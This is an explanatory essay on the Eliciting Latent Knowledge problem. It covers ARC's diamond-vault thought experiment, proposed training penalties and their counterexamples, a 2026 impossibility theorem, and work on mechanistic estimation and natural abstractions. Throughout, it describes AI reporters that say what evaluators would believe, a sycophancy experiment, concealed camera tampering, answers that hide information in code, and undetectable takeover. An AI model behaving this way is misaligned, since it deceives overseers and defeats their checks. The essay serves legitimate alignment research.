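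Friedl and colleagues prove more generally that if an evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern that an AI can learn, then every AI that performs as well as possible under all conditions will give the evaluator's answers, including the mistaken ones. (They also prove that flawless labels do not determine the outcome.) Evaluators do make such mistakes. Lang and Forré cite experiments in which language models led people who were short of time or expertise to overrate the models' answers to questions and programming tasks.

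Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, discuss earlier experiments in which strong models trained on weaker models' labels copied some of the errors but not all. They suggest that networks tend to learn simple rules first. Scattered mistakes would then have little effect because they fit no simple rule, but a mistake such as always rewarding agreement is itself a simple rule and easy to learn.

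Their own experiment shows that a habit like this can persist through training. They trained a language model to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point. Agreeing with a wrong answer earned s points, where s varied between 0.5 and 1.5 to represent evaluators who were harder or easier to please. If the values of s were spread evenly over that range, agreeing with everyone earned as many points on average as judging honestly. The model wrongly agreed at a rate of 47.4 per cent before training and 47.9 per cent afterwards. It could presumably tell which answers were wrong, since single-digit sums are easy for such a model, but training gave it no net reward for rejecting more of them.

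Harris and colleagues then trained the model again, this time stating in each prompt how easy the evaluator was to please. When they tested it with a prompt describing an evaluator who gave no credit for mere agreement, the rate of wrong agreement fell to 21.6 per cent on average, although the habit persisted in three of the nine training runs. The experimenters could label the prompts accurately because they had set the evaluators' weakness themselves, but the owners of a vault would find it harder to describe their own blind spots.

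Christiano and colleagues set labelling errors aside, although they did not think them harmless. Producing a billion labels without a mistake requires an error rate below one in a billion. They suggest ways to get closer to this. Training could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another is better. A second AI could point out how the person might be wrong, and an algorithm could find the few examples that most influence the reporter so that people could recheck them. They also argue that a training method that favoured the direct translator when the labels were perfect would still favour it if there were few enough errors, so they started with perfect labels. By their account, Yudkowsky had put more weight on the errors and expected them to be a serious obstacle for sufficiently powerful AI.

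### Why use Bayes nets if real networks aren't Bayes nets?

Christiano and colleagues expect an advanced AI to use a mixture of rules of thumb, correlations, deduction and learning, with different methods for different situations, rather than inference in one big Bayes net. People don't think in Bayes nets either, so it is fair to ask why a failure in such an artificial setting should worry anyone.

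Part of their reply comes from their method, which they describe as a game. A "builder" proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker" describes a situation in which it would produce a bad reporter. The situation only has to be coherent and physically possible, not likely, because they want a strategy that works however the AI works internally. An AI that reasons with a Bayes net is possible, so they reject any strategy that fails for it. But the breaker has to show a definite failure, in which the AI understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer, and in some clear sense knows better.

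They also claim that a real, messy AI will probably use something like Bayes-net inference at least some of the time. They think messiness is more likely to make honest reporting harder than easier. It would be odd if a method worked on a tangled network but failed on a tidy one. At most, they expect messiness to change when a method fails. In a caricatured example, a method that fails once a Bayes net exceeds 10⁹ parameters might keep working until a real network had 10¹².

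The reply is enough to show that a given strategy comes with no guarantee, which was its purpose. It doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator. That depends on what is easy for real networks to learn, which a thought experiment can't settle. But the training answers fail to distinguish the two reporters even without the assumption of Bayes nets, because the engineer's labels fit both "correct" and "looks correct to the engineer" whatever goes on inside the network. The Bayes nets matter more for the next step, where the builder tries to collect answers that only an honest reporter could give.

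### Getting better answers

If the labels fail because they record only what an observer would believe, the builder can look for a labeler who knows more than the observer. The first candidate is a trusted person who operates the vault, tries to fool people watching the video, and then labels the examples. If she tricks them into thinking that the diamond is still there, she labels it as gone.

Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and builds her plan around number 9. An observer who checks for tampering happens to think of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and decides the picture is genuine. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the answer wrong and loses points, while the direct translator gets it right.

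The breaker's answer is a reporter that simulates a more careful person. The operator's trick was something a human could think of, so an observer who checked all hundred flaws would have found it, and so would a reporter that draws the best conclusions it can from everything people know. Choosing a trick that is harder to find wouldn't make the operator's labels favour the direct translator either. If the predictor correctly forecast that the video would look normal, it must have worked out how the trick would succeed, and the reporter should be able to do the same. If the predictor missed the trick, the direct translator will be wrong as well.

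After training, a powerful AI might tamper with the camera through an undiscovered physical effect in its transistors. Even the most careful person would see nothing wrong with the plan, so the improved simulator would report that the diamond was safe.

The next proposal is to use AI assistants to extend what people know. The assistants could speed up science, suggest hypotheses and explain the results until the operator understood the transistors too. Several proposed methods aim to make such help trustworthy, roughly by breaking a hard task into pieces small enough for a person to check. In debate, for example, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Christiano and colleagues assume that all this works perfectly and still find a counterexample.

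Their counterexample is that gradient descent may find a good predictive model with far less computation than people and their assistants would need to understand the same facts explicitly. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, with one that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second might take much more computation to train. If the vault's AI learns facts that science could discover only with far more computation, it will be able to use some facts that the operator can't. The bad reporter then simulates a person with the best understanding that the available computation allows. It fits all the labels but fails on tampering that such a person couldn't understand.

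This counterexample depends on two disputable premises. The first is that a solution must cost only a little more than the unsafe AI it replaces. Christiano and colleagues require this because they want to remove the economic incentive to take the risk, but a government willing to spend a hundred times as much would not need to meet that requirement. The second is that gradient descent can far outperform assisted science, which Christiano and colleagues call plausible and invite the builder to argue against.

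Imitative generalization is the idea that if gradient descent finds better models than science does, perhaps people could adopt one of those models as their own. The note *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* gives the motive, which is that overseers need the knowledge their models have, but training can cover only questions that people can answer. The procedure searches through possible changes to the human Bayes net and estimates what a person would predict after adopting each one. It scores each change by how accurate those predictions are, with a penalty for changes that people find improbable. The operator then adopts the change with the best score, runs the vault with this improved understanding, and labels the results.

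With luck, the change would add facts about transistors and leave "diamond" and "robber" as they were. But the search selects for good predictions, and the net that predicts best might not contain those nodes. Or it might keep the names but change their meanings, which would be worse if the operator didn't notice. She could then predict every pixel of the video without knowing whether the diamond was in the room. This problem is called ontology mismatch. The earlier counterexamples depended only on facts that people didn't know, but in this one the operator has all the knowledge and can't express it in terms of the things she cares about.

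Christiano and colleagues think progress is still possible. They imagine that aliens who are simulating our universe hand us the program. Discovering its rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but with the code and a video of ourselves walking about, we might locate ourselves in the program within a few years. Once we found the right correspondence, it might be obviously right. If people could reliably recognise a correct correspondence, that ability could be used to train a reporter. But nobody had yet described how they would recognise one in an arbitrary net. Searching for a reporter that agrees with labelled examples could produce another human simulator.

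In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new ideas and received 197 proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, most of them explored approaches ARC had already considered. Some relied on better evidence. One idea was that an AI could help design new sensors or experiments to expose tampering. Another was that a reporter might learn to recognize hidden tampering from visible tampering if the two were similar enough, for instance because both exploited the same unknown physics. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes cases that ARC thinks would defeat both ideas. The overlap between the proposals and ARC's earlier work suggests that ARC had not missed an easy approach, although entrants who had just read its report were likely to think along similar lines.

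### Which mismatches are worst

The simplest kind of mismatch is between an AI that thinks in atoms and people who think in solid objects. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this mismatch is likely, and they think it would be one of the easier kinds to handle, because scientists are good at working out how large things are made of small ones and the right translation should be relatively easy to tell from the wrong ones.

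An AI that forecasts society from laws about the spread of ideas is harder to question. Suppose someone asks it whether a particular neighbour is happy. The AI can probably predict what the neighbour would say, since it is good at predicting observations, but that is the kind of answer a human simulator gives. To answer honestly, the reporter would have to work out the neighbour's state of mind from laws that have no term for it.

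They worried most about the messy mismatch, where a model reflects reality well but we lack the words to describe it. The AI's methods of thinking might be mixed together with its beliefs about particular things, or it might reason from many useful correlations that don't form a hierarchy. They gave no worked example, and one would be hard to give, since any case they could describe clearly would not be of this kind. They didn't rule out that AI thinking would turn out to be familiar, but they thought nobody knew enough to rely on that.

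The fear therefore depends on a guess about how AIs represent the world, and evidence could weaken it. If networks usually store "the diamond is in the room" in some simple form, the operator will not lose the concept, and the third counterexample will rarely arise in practice. But the human simulator would still fit the labels, as it does in the engineer's case, where both sides share all their concepts.

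### Learned optimization, the other part of ELK

Besides drawing inferences from a fixed model, a predictor may learn or plan while it works, which ARC calls learned optimization. For instance, a predictor that has identified the objects in the vault might train a small, fast model of how they interact. Some of the predictor's knowledge would then exist only in that inner model.

The main reporter would need to create an inner reporter for the inner model to get at this knowledge, and the original problem would recur one level down. People would have taken great care to train the main reporter to be honest, but nothing would make the system take the same care with the inner one. It could train the inner reporter to say what people would say. Christiano and colleagues call the result a meta-human-simulator. A predictor might also use an inner model to choose plans, including plans for scoring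 well in training, and it might behave differently once it could tell that training was over.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (ELK) starts with the Bayes-net case because it treats that as the base case. It is hard to say how an inner learning process should produce an honest reporter when nobody knows how to get one from the outer process. The paper gives some rough ideas for learned optimization, including having people apply an ELK method directly to the inner model, but says they can't be judged until the simpler problem is solved.

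This is why they were so unsure how much of ELK was ontology identification. At their lower figure of 5 per cent, a complete solution for Bayes nets would leave almost all of the work undone. They thought their existing techniques might be close to solving ontology identification, with most of the remaining difficulty coming from learned optimization. But they did not think the two problems could be cleanly separated. They were sceptical of research that assumes one is solved in order to study the other, because they expected it to miss the hardest difficulties.

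## Attempts to make training select the honest translation

When two reporters give the same answers to every training question, a trainer can still choose between them by how they compute those answers. Christiano and colleagues considered five ways of doing this. In each, training minimises the sum

question-answering loss + penalty,

where the penalty depends on the reporter's internal workings. Since flawless labels give the direct translator and the human simulator the same loss, training should produce whichever has the lower penalty. The builder's job is to find a penalty that is always lower for the direct translator.

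### Penalties for complexity and computation time

A human simulator has to contain a whole human model of the world, plus a procedure for drawing inferences from it. A direct translator only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor's model. The translator may well be simpler, so the builder could penalise complexity, for example by stopping training early or using weight decay, which keeps a network's parameters small.

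However, the simulator's complexity depends only on the human model, while the translator's grows with the distance between the human model and the predictor's. Suppose the simulator has a complexity of 1,000 units, and the translator has 100 for each layer of abstraction between human concepts and the predictor's. With four layers (say rigid bodies, molecules, atoms and fields), the translator's complexity is 400, so training produces the translator. At ten layers the two reporters are equally complex. At eleven the translator's complexity is 1,100, so training produces the simulator.

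The builder could respond by training a separate reporter for each question. The translator would then need only a few concepts, while the simulator would still need most of the human model to answer even one question well. If the translator then needed only 10 units per layer, the two would still tie, but at a hundred layers instead of ten. Christiano and colleagues concede that the physical world has only finite complexity, so nobody could add layers forever. They think other kinds of mismatch could also make translation complicated, and that translation might already be quite complex for the networks of 2021.

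They had more hope for a penalty on computation time. To answer a single question, the simulator must perform inference in the whole human model, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already inferred. Looking it up can still take a lot of computation, since in a predictor with 10¹³ nodes almost any answer might depend on a great many of them. But the simulator's computation can grow too, because it draws the best conclusions it can from the evidence, and some inferences are extremely hard. The translator can reuse the predictor's work on these, and the computation this saves may grow as predictors get bigger.

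The saved computation only matters if the training questions require hard inferences. If they don't, the simulator needs a fixed amount of computation, and a large enough predictor again makes the translator slower. Harder questions don't always help. If the answer depends on an encrypted message, for example, the simulator can't work it out, but the predictor probably can't decrypt the message either, so the translator has nothing to look up. The builder needs questions that are hard to answer from the video but easy to answer from the predictor's internal state, and the labelers still have to know the right answers. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that such a dataset exists.

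### Penalties for reading late variables

The order of the predictor's calculations can also be used to tell the reporters apart. The forecast video comes last, because no further computation is needed once the forecast is made. The simulator has to read the video, but the translator can read the nodes that represent the diamond, which the predictor computes earlier. The builder can therefore penalise a reporter for all the computation that went into the nodes it reads. An additional penalty on the reporter's own computation stops it from reading only the raw inputs and then repeating the predictor's work.

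Suppose a robber uses a fake screen to hide the theft of the diamond, and the screen later rips. The translator can answer "no, the diamond is not in the room" as soon as the predictor has predicted the theft, but the simulator can answer only after the predictor has predicted whether the screen will rip, since that determines what people will believe.

In other cases, however, the predictor works out what people will believe before it works out what will happen. A more careful robber hacks the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the predictor has worked out that the hack succeeded, it can tell that people will think the diamond is safe. Working out whether the robber goes on to take it may require far more computation. A reporter can avoid that computation by answering "yes" as soon as it can tell either that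 the diamond will be there or that people will think so. If this shortcut ever saves computation in training, the penalty favours it, and the reporter will miss the careful robber's theft.

### Penalties for fitting many predictors, and for inconsistency

A translator is specific to one predictor. To find out whether the diamond is in the room, it might check whether node 38 and node 187 have the same value. If someone rearranged the predictor's internals, this check would produce gibberish. The simulator would still work with any predictor that represented the video in the same way. The builder can therefore count the predictors with which a reporter gives plausible-looking answers, and add a penalty that grows with the logarithm of that number.

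A simulator can avoid this penalty by memorising a description of its predictor and giving nonsensical answers whenever the predictor it is given doesn't match. It then works with only one predictor, which is as specific as a reporter can be. The check needs little extra computation, but the simulator has to store the description. In the earlier example with eleven layers, the translator's total was 1,100 units. If the description takes 50 units, the simulator's total is 1,050 and training still selects the simulator. If the description takes 5,000, the simulator's total is 6,000 and training selects the translator.

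This penalty therefore fails only for a predictor that is short to describe but hard to translate. A simulation of physics could be like that, since a few laws can govern a huge number of atoms. Christiano and colleagues thought the approach had significant promise when the reporter is much less complex than the predictor, which they considered the typical case.

Their last penalty compares answers across different inputs. Suppose two forecasts involve nearly the same actions, but a person can see the tampering in only one of them. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the visible case looks like a simulator. There may also be subtler signs, such as correlations between answers that would make more sense if the reporter were using a different model from the predictor's. A simulator that treats each input separately may give inconsistent answers. If the trainer picks the sets of inputs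 at random, the simulator would have to allow for an enormous number of possible comparisons, and answering honestly might become the easiest way to pass.

Christiano and colleagues suspect that a reporter could always cheat by choosing answers that are consistent with each other. If consistency checks alone could establish the truth, people would not need to prefer simple theories to complicated ones that fit the same facts. Cheating might also take little computation, because the checks depend mostly on what humans would notice, which stays the same as the predictor grows. They call this argument "very far from watertight".

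A counterexample only has to be possible, even if it is unlikely, so these five failures are less discouraging than they look. Christiano and colleagues had at first thought the core of the problem was to find any loss function that preferred the direct translator. After working through the penalties, they were no longer sure there was a fundamental difficulty. Christiano gave a 50 per cent chance that a worst-case solution was possible, meaning one that works however training shapes the AI internally, and a 25 per cent chance of major progress within a year.

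### What the ELK prize added

The 2022 contest brought in many more proposals of this kind. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, a total of $274,000. A proposal could win a prize by surviving all the counterexamples ARC had already listed. ARC then described new counterexamples to the winning proposals, so a prize did not mean that a proposal worked.

Sam Marks proposed that a reporter's answers should change only a little when the world changes only a little. For example, a robber might put up a screen showing a false picture, taking one second on the first attempt, half a second on the second, and so on. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames of the video, so nobody can see it happen. The direct translator gives much the same answers for the ninth and tenth attempts, while the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe".

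To penalise such jumps, a trainer has to measure how much the world has changed. The obvious measure is the change in the predictor's activations (the numbers it computes along the way), but this could penalise an honest reporter too. A predictor might store its knowledge as something like sentences, and inserting the word "not" into a sentence is a small change that reverses a fact, so an honest reporter's answers would also jump.

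The most popular prizewinning idea was to reward a reporter whose answers help another AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. The hope is that honest answers carry the most useful information. But a dishonest reporter could pass on information in code, for example in how it phrased its answers. If the trainer allowed only short answers, the reporter could encode information in its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The trainer could forbid irrelevant questions, but whether someone has tampered with the camera is relevant and sometimes impossible to check, so the reporter could encode information in that answer too.

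Abram Demski proposed using the reporter to run hypothetical cases. The trainer makes the smallest change to the predictor's state that gets the reporter to say the diamond is gone, reruns the predictor's later calculations, and asks a person whether the reporter's other answers still make sense. This should expose a reporter whose answers are unrelated to the predictor's model of the vault. ARC's counterexample is a simulator that checks one part of the predictor's state for signs of interference. The smallest change is then a tiny one to that part, and it indicates which hypothetical to describe. The simulator answers as a person would if asked to imagine that the diamond was gone.

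Several entrants suggested growing the predictor gradually and penalising only the change from each reporter to the next. In the complexity example, adding an eleventh layer to the translator incurs a penalty of 100 units, while switching to a simulator incurs 1,000, so training would keep extending the translator. ARC compares this to a common hope among machine-learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because small updates are enough to keep it so.

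But a predictor may also start to make predictions in a completely new way. In the Game of Life, it could switch from tracking individual cells to tracking the patterns that move across the grid. If a translator for the new method takes 1,500 units from scratch, adding a simulator takes fewer, at 1,000. The reporter would then translate knowledge stored in the old form and simulate a person wherever the predictor uses the new one.

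ARC said that the contest brought it some perspectives, tricks and counterexamples it had not seen before. The contest also showed how much has to go wrong for the best proposals to fail. ARC's first counterexamples needed little more than a simulator that was simpler and faster than the translator. Its counterexample to the proposal to help another AI also required assuming that a reporter could hide a code in plausible answers with little computation, which ARC called "a substantive additional pessimistic assumption". ARC was also unsure whether its counterexample to compressing the predictor's state was computationally feasible. A method that fails only under several such assumptions at once may still be worth using, even though it isn't guaranteed to work.

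### Where would knowledge of our values come from?

An argument on the forum LessWrong is the source of the earlier question about where a translation learned from purely factual answers would get information about human values. The argument's proponents wanted to show that no automatic method could guarantee a safe translation.

They define such a method by two requirements. For safety, the reporter must never answer "yes" when the truth is "no", although it may wrongly answer "no". For generalisation, it must answer "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set, the cases that people can label themselves. Suppose a method always meets both requirements. People use it to train a reporter and find a new case where the reporter answers "yes". The safety requirement guarantees that this answer is right, so they add the case to the training data and run the method again. If they can always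 find another predictor whose computation is useful for the remaining cases, the process can stop only when there are no cases left. They would then have a reporter that answers every case correctly, having started from a limited set of easy labels.

Some of those cases would be so unfamiliar that people would have to decide how to extend their concepts. In the proponents' example, the people at a paragliding event distinguished between licensed and unlicensed pilots. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local licence. People could reasonably adjust the categories in several ways, and they chose according to their goals. A reporter that extended the concept correctly would have to know those goals, but it would have learned only from factual answers. A reporter that did not extend the concept to such cases would still have to recognise when people would want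 to change their concepts, which also depends on their values.

The proponents did not manage to turn this into a proof of impossibility, and commenters found several gaps. One pointed out that the argument starts with questions that have an objective answer in every case considered, while the puzzle about values comes from cases where the question has become ambiguous. Christiano and colleagues exclude such cases. Another commenter suggested that a reporter could answer "ambiguous", and the vault's AI could then look only for plans under which the diamond is unambiguously safe.

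The proponents replied that recognising a doubtful case may require knowledge of our values. Suppose a surgical robot turns someone's dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog's organs all work, but it can't live on any food on Earth, so it starves. Turning a diamond into its mirror image does no harm, and neither does moving or rotating the dog. A system would have to know what people value in each to see that mirroring is acceptable for the diamond but not for the dog. The owner could also ask the factual question of whether the dog will be able to eat, but she would have to think of it first.

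Other commenters objected that repeated training can't produce information beyond what is in the original labels and the method's assumptions. Real guarantees also fall short of certainty. If each round had an independent 1 per cent chance of adding a false label, the chance of completing 100 rounds without one would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A reporter could also keep improving for ever without learning anything important. For example, one that recognises essays about astrology up to a certain length might learn in each round to ignore one more blank space at the end.

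The proponents agreed that the repetition makes no sense as a method. They had meant it to show that the two requirements lead to an absurd result. The argument gives a reason to doubt any promise of perfect safety on cases far from the training data, but much less reason to doubt that a reporter could reliably report whether a diamond is in a room.

### The 2026 impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues did prove an impossibility theorem, in June 2026, about training an AI with feedback on its answers. They describe the world by a causal model M*, which is like a Bayes net but also specifies what would happen if some part of the world changed. The AI's beliefs form a second causal model, Mᴬ. Someone asks the AI for the value of a variable Y, such as whether a piece of code is correct, and it answers y. The answer is truthful if Y really has the value y. It is honest if y is the AI's best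 guess, which means that

P(Y = y | what the AI observes) ≥ P(Y = ŷ | what the AI observes)

for every other possible answer ŷ, with the probabilities taken from Mᴬ.

A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99 per cent accuracy will sometimes repeat a mistaken report, and is then honest but not truthful. The same is true of a referee who overrules linesmen when they are right, wrongly believing that they have taken bribes. Friedl and colleagues show that, in suitable environments, honesty and truthfulness coincide for an AI that is capable enough and has enough information to determine the answer. A trainer who always knew the truth could therefore reward honesty in such an AI by rewarding true answers.

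A real evaluator can only reward answers that match its own best guess. Friedl and colleagues say that the evaluator makes a learnable mistake if, given what the AI observes in some training situation, the evaluator's most probable guess differs from the most probable true answer. Suppose a piece of code looks tidy, but the evidence gives an 80 per cent probability that it has a flaw and a 90 per cent probability that the engineer will mark it as correct. If the AI gets a reward of 1 for matching the engineer and 0 otherwise, "correct" gets 0.9 on average and "flawed" gets 0.1, so the best-performing AI answers "correct". Friedl and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem that an AI that performs as well as possible under all conditions must have an accurate model of the world. Such an AI also believes that the code is flawed, so its answer is dishonest.

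This result makes the penalties harder to use. If the labels were flawless, the penalties would only need to give the direct translator a slight advantage. But when the labels contain mistakes that a model can learn, the direct translator has a higher loss, and the advantage has to outweigh that.

The other theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Friedl and colleagues compare a goal U, which rewards the true answer, with a goal Ũ, which rewards the answer the evaluator would give. The proof has three steps.

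1. In every training situation the evaluator is right, so the same answers are best for both goals.
2. An AI that pursues Ũ everywhere therefore performs perfectly in training. If the training strategy might output any AI that performs perfectly, it might output this one.
3. In some situation outside training the evaluator is wrong, and there the AI repeats the evaluator's mistake.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption in its second step. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two AIs if, for all its developers know, it may output either of them. Their theorem covers only strategies that are indifferent between all the AIs that perform perfectly in training. A strategy would no longer be indifferent if it included a penalty that reliably favoured the direct translator, or a method that rejected simulators after inspecting their internals. The theorem doesn't rule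 out either. It shows that an indifferent strategy might produce a simulator, but not how often it would.

The assumption that M* and Mᴬ contain the same variables also rules out ontology mismatch. Friedl and colleagues leave for future work the question of what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the AI's world model, so despite its title, the paper leaves ontology identification open.

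### Explaining a network's behaviour from its weights

ARC now hopes to get round the limits of feedback on behaviour by predicting a network's behaviour from its weights, including in situations that never came up in training. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, describes this change of direction. The visitor thought ELK made sense philosophically but had trouble turning it into experiments on current systems. ARC's new aim is easier to test because its predictions are numbers that anyone can check by running the network.

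*Competing with sampling* (Eric Neyman, Alignment Research Center, 2025) explains how understanding an AI can help developers estimate how often it will cause rare catastrophes. Suppose they have a detector that labels each of the AI's outputs as catastrophic or not. They could run the AI on random inputs and count the catastrophes, but if catastrophes were rare, they would probably see none. If they understood the system well enough to know that the detector reports a catastrophe only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million, they could multiply the three probabilities to get 10⁻¹⁸. Counting catastrophes would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about 3 million in total.

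ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that understanding of this kind is always possible. Sampling estimates a network's average output by running it on N random inputs and averaging the results, with an expected squared error equal to the variance of the outputs divided by N. According to the principle, every network has an explanation, not much longer than the list of its weights, that lets an algorithm estimate the average output at least as accurately in about the same time. To stop the explanation from just stating the answer, ARC requires the algorithm to match sampling's accuracy on average across many randomly chosen questions about the network. On trained networks, ARC expects the algorithm to do much better than sampling, because these networks contain a lot of structure.

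The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", a word that ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it may never extrapolate from behaviour it has examined to behaviour it hasn't. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, the explanation suggests an average output of 0, and the algorithm finds an output of 1 on each of a hundred inputs. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic algorithm would give 100/2ⁿ, because it would keep the estimate of 0 for the other inputs until there was a reason to change it. This restriction matters if a network might behave well only when it is being tested.

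Only the algorithm would use these explanations, so each one could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. This differs from most interpretability research, which tries to give people a partial understanding of a network.

The Alignment Research Center's main result so far, in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), is about untrained multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network, with random weights. The algorithm follows an approximate probability distribution through the layers and never runs the network on an input. For a fixed number of layers, it reaches a given accuracy faster than sampling by a factor of n, the number of units in each layer. With four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. Sampling N inputs is nearly useless for estimating the probability of an event much rarer than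 one in N, but with a similar amount of arithmetic the algorithm sometimes came within 30 per cent of the right probability for events 100 times rarer than one in N.

Trained networks are much harder, because training creates patterns that the algorithm does not track. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of tiny trained networks, including one with only 432 parameters. ARC would consider matching sampling on most of the larger ones a major breakthrough. AIcrowd, which is running a contest with ARC to improve the methods, says that they break down as the number of layers grows, even for random networks.

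The Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to watch a network during training, record each new piece of structure as it forms, and use these records to improve its estimates. But in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC researcher Michael Winer writes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure to find good small examples would be "a huge red flag".

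The part of the programme closest to ELK is mechanistic anomaly detection, which means noticing when a network gets a good result for the wrong reasons. In the vault, the camera usually shows a diamond because there is one in front of it. If a forecast showed the same picture for a different reason, such as a hacked camera, the owners would want a warning. According to Winer, nobody has stated this hope as a precise mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly given it lower priority.

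### Christiano's return

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, and that September he also joined OpenAI's board (Axios, *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*, 2026). He explains in *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) that he went back because he wants another approach ready in case existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He puts the chance of that at 20 to 30 per cent. ARC plans to find mechanistic explanations of how powerful networks behave in training, use them to predict how the networks will behave elsewhere, and build those predictions into a better loss function.

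The plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that every surprising result of a computation has a good explanation. Christiano thinks this is very likely, since mathematicians and physicists have eventually found one in essentially every case. The second is that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it, so if gradient descent can find a network, it can also find the explanation. He thinks this is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks there is a significant chance of learning within 6 to 12 months if the plan is failing.

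Any loss function based on behaviour gives the same score to two networks that behave identically in training, and the theorem of Friedl and colleagues depends on this. If these attempts succeeded, that condition would no longer hold, because a loss function based on how the networks work could give them different scores if one would behave badly later.

It would not by itself translate the network's concepts into ours. In reply to a reader's question, Christiano wrote that ARC's methods would never report that a model is "trying" to do something. They would answer questions with precisely defined answers, such as how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. That probability should rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over. But if the model could take over in a way that no investigation would reveal, asking this question would not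 expose the takeover, just as asking about the video does not expose a hidden theft.

To cover such cases, the question has to be about the diamond itself, and ARC would have to define "diamond" without relying on what people can see. Christiano would like to define a diamond's presence as whatever property causes the regularities people observe when one is there. He has some ideas about why this should work, but says they are "far from a complete story".

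## Whether AI systems come to share human concepts unaided

If a diamond is whatever causes the regularities that people observe around diamonds, an AI that learns about the same regularities may form the same concept without help. The natural abstraction hypothesis is a general version of this idea. The alignment researcher John Wentworth divided it into three claims in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). The first is that, for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything that matters for predicting things far away in space or time. For example, it is enough to know the angle a gear has turned through, without tracking its vast number of atoms, to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. The second is that these summaries are the objects and categories people use in everyday thought, and the third is that many kinds of mind, including AIs, learn to use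 roughly the same ones.

If all this is true, translation would be much easier. The AI's world model would contain something that stands for a diamond, so the translation map τ could be simple for that concept. People who adopted the AI's model would not lose track of the diamond among unfamiliar variables, and an agent that revised its physics would probably still have a category for diamonds. But the human simulator would still fit the training answers.

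The benefit also depends on the concepts being nearly unique. A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* pointed out that an abstraction can be useful without being the only useful one, and cited rival schools in science as evidence against uniqueness. The commenter was still optimistic, because an AI might collect enough useful abstractions for ours to be among them.

### Why a gas has such a short summary

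The standard example is an ideal gas, which *The Plan − 2025 Update* (Wentworth, 2025) describes as little molecules bouncing around in a box. Each collision multiplies any error in an observer's knowledge of the molecules' motion. If each collision made the error ten times larger, someone who knew a molecule's direction to one part in 10²⁰ would lose track of it after about twenty collisions. A molecule in ordinary air collides billions of times a second. A better instrument would hardly help, because ten times the precision would let the observer track the molecule for only one more collision.

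Collisions between gas molecules don't change the total energy, the number of molecules or the volume of the box. After a short time, these are the only facts about the starting conditions that still help to predict the gas. The best prediction anyone can make of a single molecule's velocity is the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probability of each velocity at a given temperature. The same is true for a physicist, an alien or a superintelligence. *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) quotes Nate Soares's observation that only someone who knew the starting conditions precisely enough, and could simulate the whole history, would do better.

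The argument is promising for AI because it depends on the gas and hardly at all on the observer's mind. But a gas is an unusually favourable case. A library also has an energy and a volume, but most of what matters about it is in the books, and chaos doesn't erase that. To cover such cases, Wentworth needs a more general description of the information that survives. His Telephone Theorem, which is a start, shows that information can travel a long way or last a long time only if every step approximately conserves it. An observer can therefore recover it from many places or moments, just as any small chunk of the gas gives roughly the same temperature.

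### Natural latents

In *Natural Abstractions*, Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan (2023) separate the claim that many minds share concepts from Wentworth's mathematical description of those concepts. The description could be wrong even if the claim is true. The current form of the description is the natural latent. A latent is a variable, such as the temperature of a gas or the bias of a coin, that a model uses to explain observations.

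Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent Λ natural over two observations X₁ and X₂ if it meets two conditions. Mediation means that, for someone who already knows Λ, learning X₁ is no further help in predicting X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

Redundancy means that either observation alone is enough to work out Λ:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

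Temperature roughly meets both conditions for two well-separated chunks of a gas. Either chunk is enough to estimate the temperature, and the chunks have nothing else useful in common. Everyday categories may work similarly. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* gives the example of two random groups of a thousand or more dogs. Either group is enough to learn what dogs are generally like, and someone who already knows that learns nothing more about one group by studying the other.

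Wentworth and Lorell prove that any mediating latent determines every redundant latent. For discrete latents, the proof takes three steps. Let Λ mediate between X₁ and X₂, and let Λ′ be redundant over them. For any value λ of Λ, let p be the probability that Λ′ takes the value a, given that Λ = λ.

1. Since Λ′ is redundant, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are both equal to it. The probability that both equal a is therefore p.
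2. Since Λ mediates, X₁ and X₂ are independent given λ, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). The probability that both equal a is therefore p × p.
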